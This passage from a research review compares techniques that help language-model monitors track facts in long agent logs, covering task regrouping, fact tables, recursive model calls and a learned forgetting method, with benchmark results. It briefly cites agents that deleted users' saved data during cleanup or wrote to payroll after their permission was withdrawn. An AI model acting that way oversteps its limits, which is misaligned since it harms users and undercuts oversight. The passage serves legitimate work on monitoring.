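One of their tests uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitor gets only the part of each session before the objection, and has to identify the decision the user should have checked and cite the evidence for it.

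After regrouping, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often, with gains of 3 to 12 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55% to 61% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 48% to 60%. With only 100 sessions, many of the individual gains could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all eight models improved.

Sun and colleagues also compared sessions by length for three of the models. Without regrouping, these models cited correct evidence in 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions and 42.2% of the longest third. Regrouping raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 points, less than half of the difference. Longer sessions differ in other ways too, and the researchers did not vary the number of similar items.

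Grouping by task is one of the few remedies with a measured benefit for monitors, and it requires few resources, but the test covers only software work. It would bring the four steps of the payroll transfer together only if the log linked them to the same task.

### Keeping the facts in a table

A short program can track the permissions in the fourteen-line log by keeping one current entry for each agent and folder:

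```
for each line, in order of time:
    if the line grants or changes a permission:
        table[agent, folder] = the new permission
    if the line records a write:
        report it unless table[agent, folder] is "may write"
```

The 11:30 line overwrites agent-07's entry, so the old value can't interfere and the program reports only the 14:10 write. The program would fail if an administrator had withdrawn the permission in an email that said "please keep 07 out of payroll from now on". A language model would then have to build the table, and it could make mistakes.

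*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a table of this kind on long conversations. The system uses a model to extract facts and to combine information about the same person, project or object from different conversations into one record. It then checks the original dialogue to see whether it has merged two different things. To answer a question, the answering model reads only selected facts and records. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on 1,540 questions, with a separate column for the 282 that require combining several pieces of evidence.

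| What the model read | Average tokens | All questions | Questions that combine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 20,441 | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| 10 facts | 1,153 | 85.3% | 77.0% |
| 10 facts and 10 entity records | 2,907 | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| 30 facts | 3,501 | 85.7% | 81.2% |

The entity records helped most with questions that combine evidence, and they helped more than a larger number of separate facts did. Reading the whole conversation was slightly better for questions about a single fact (92.2% compared with 90.5%). Part of the overall gain came from questions about time, where fixed rules had already turned phrases like "last week" into dates.

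The table improved accuracy less on the questions most relevant to withdrawn permissions. A second test has 78 questions about information that changed during the conversations. The model answered 71 correctly when it read everything, 71 with selected facts, and 73 with facts and entity records. The table still saved about 97% of the tokens on this test.

Building the table also takes compute. The system reads every conversation in full and some passages again, so answering a single question this way could take more compute than having a model read the log once. The extra compute is easier to justify when many questions concern the same log. Huang and colleagues tested recall of conversations, not monitoring, where a mistake in the table could do more harm. If the model recorded agent-07's withdrawal under agent-05, every later check would rely on that error. Linking each record to its source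 lines would at least let an auditor find the error.

Coding agents can use a simpler version of the same idea. They often read a file, change it and read it again, which leaves several outdated copies in the context. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with one current copy of each file. Across 573 programming tasks and four models, this reduced the average input by 9% to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cost per task on one benchmark fell from $5.27 to $2.62.

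Removing the outdated copies changed the share of tasks solved by less than 1.5 percentage points for every model. If those copies had caused many of the failures, removing them should have helped more. However, the models solved only 19% to 30% of the tasks, so other difficulties may have hidden a benefit. A monitor would need the old versions for some questions, such as whether an earlier write was legitimate.

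### Models that call themselves on parts of a text

Code alone is not enough when each entry requires judgement. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) combines code with many small judgements by a language model. The system stores the long text outside the main model's context. The main model receives little more than the text's length and opening, and it writes code that searches the text, splits it, sends the pieces to other model calls and collects the answers.

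The main model was GPT-5, and the calls used the smaller GPT-5-mini. One test came from Oolong, and a harder version of it, built for the study, has questions about pairs of entries. The table shows scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Cost | Pairs, 32,000 tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text directly | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
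| Code only | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| Code and model calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Code and up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

On Oolong, code alone did worse than direct reading. Without model calls, the code sometimes had to classify entries by keywords. Adding model calls raised the score above direct reading but roughly tripled the average cost. A typical run was cheaper than direct reading, but a few very expensive runs, in which the system had trouble finding an answer, raised the average.

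The result on pairs matters for the payroll transfer because finding the transfer requires connecting one agent's actions with another's. GPT-5 could barely answer questions about pairs by reading the text directly, even at 32,000 tokens. The test had only 20 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Adding levels of calls doesn't always help. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 on Oolong with one level and 26.0 with two. It often wrote faulty code, and those errors spread into the extra calls. Pham and colleagues found with their conflicting memos that the choice of tools matters for newer models too.

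These tests cover counting and comparison, not monitoring. They also change three things at once: how much text the model reads at a time, the number of competing facts and the number of answers per call. An auditor may not care which change helped, but the results can't show that the system specifically reduces interference.

### Teaching a model to forget

Developers could also change how a model treats outdated text. Ying Xie's *Learning to Forget*, from March 2026, proposes a method called SleepGate, inspired by the idea that the brain weakens some memories during sleep. One part of the system marks an entry as outdated when a later entry seems to concern the same thing. A small network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the system adjusts its attention score:

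```
new attention score = old score + 5 × ln(r)
```

An entry with r = 1 keeps its score, while one with r = 0.01 loses about 23 points, which reduces its attention weight by a factor of about ten billion. In the agent log, this could leave the 11:30 line's score unchanged and almost remove the 09:03 line from the calculation.

Xie tested the method on a model with 793,000 parameters, less than a thousandth the size of most models in the recall tests. The model read artificial symbols that updated a single entity and had to return that entity's latest value.

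| Values given to the entity | Correct with SleepGate | Correct with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.5% |

We can learn little about interference from the comparison with ordinary attention, because the ordinary model had apparently not learned the task. It was right only 8% of the time even with a single value, when there was nothing to confuse it with.

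SleepGate also failed as updates accumulated. With 30 values, it returned an outdated one 62% of the time. Xie suggests that the network may not have recognised many entries as outdated, or that the many suppressed entries may together still have drawn too much attention. The first explanation seems more likely, because 29 entries, each weakened ten-billion-fold, would have almost no combined effect unless their original scores were far higher than the current entry's.

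The method would have to work on ordinary language in a much larger model before it could help a monitor. Most companies could not add it themselves to a model whose developer keeps its parameters private.

### Longer reasoning

Letting a model reason for longer requires no new software, but the evidence that it helped 2025 models is mixed. Longer reasoning seldom helped in Wang and Sun's update test, and on the Oolong benchmark it helped GPT-5-nano only in the shorter contexts.

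Results for newer models don't show how much reasoning reduces the confusion. OpenAI published no scores at lower reasoning effort to compare with GPT-6 Astra's MRCR results. Caldwell and colleagues turned reasoning on for every judge that supported it, so their results can't isolate its effect. No published test seems to change only how long a model from 2026 reasons about a log full of outdated values.

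How a model organises its reasoning may matter as much as how much it reasons. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 difficult problems with many connected steps. It solved 38.7% by ordinary reasoning and 50.6% when it could use code and call other models. With hints about how to divide the problems, it solved 65.6%. Without the hints, however, its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. These problems test long reasoning rather than recall from a crowded text.

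Longer reasoning also uses more tokens, and a model can run out before it answers, as Gemini 3 Pro often did on Oolong. If a monitor has to approve each action before it happens, longer reasoning also delays the agent.
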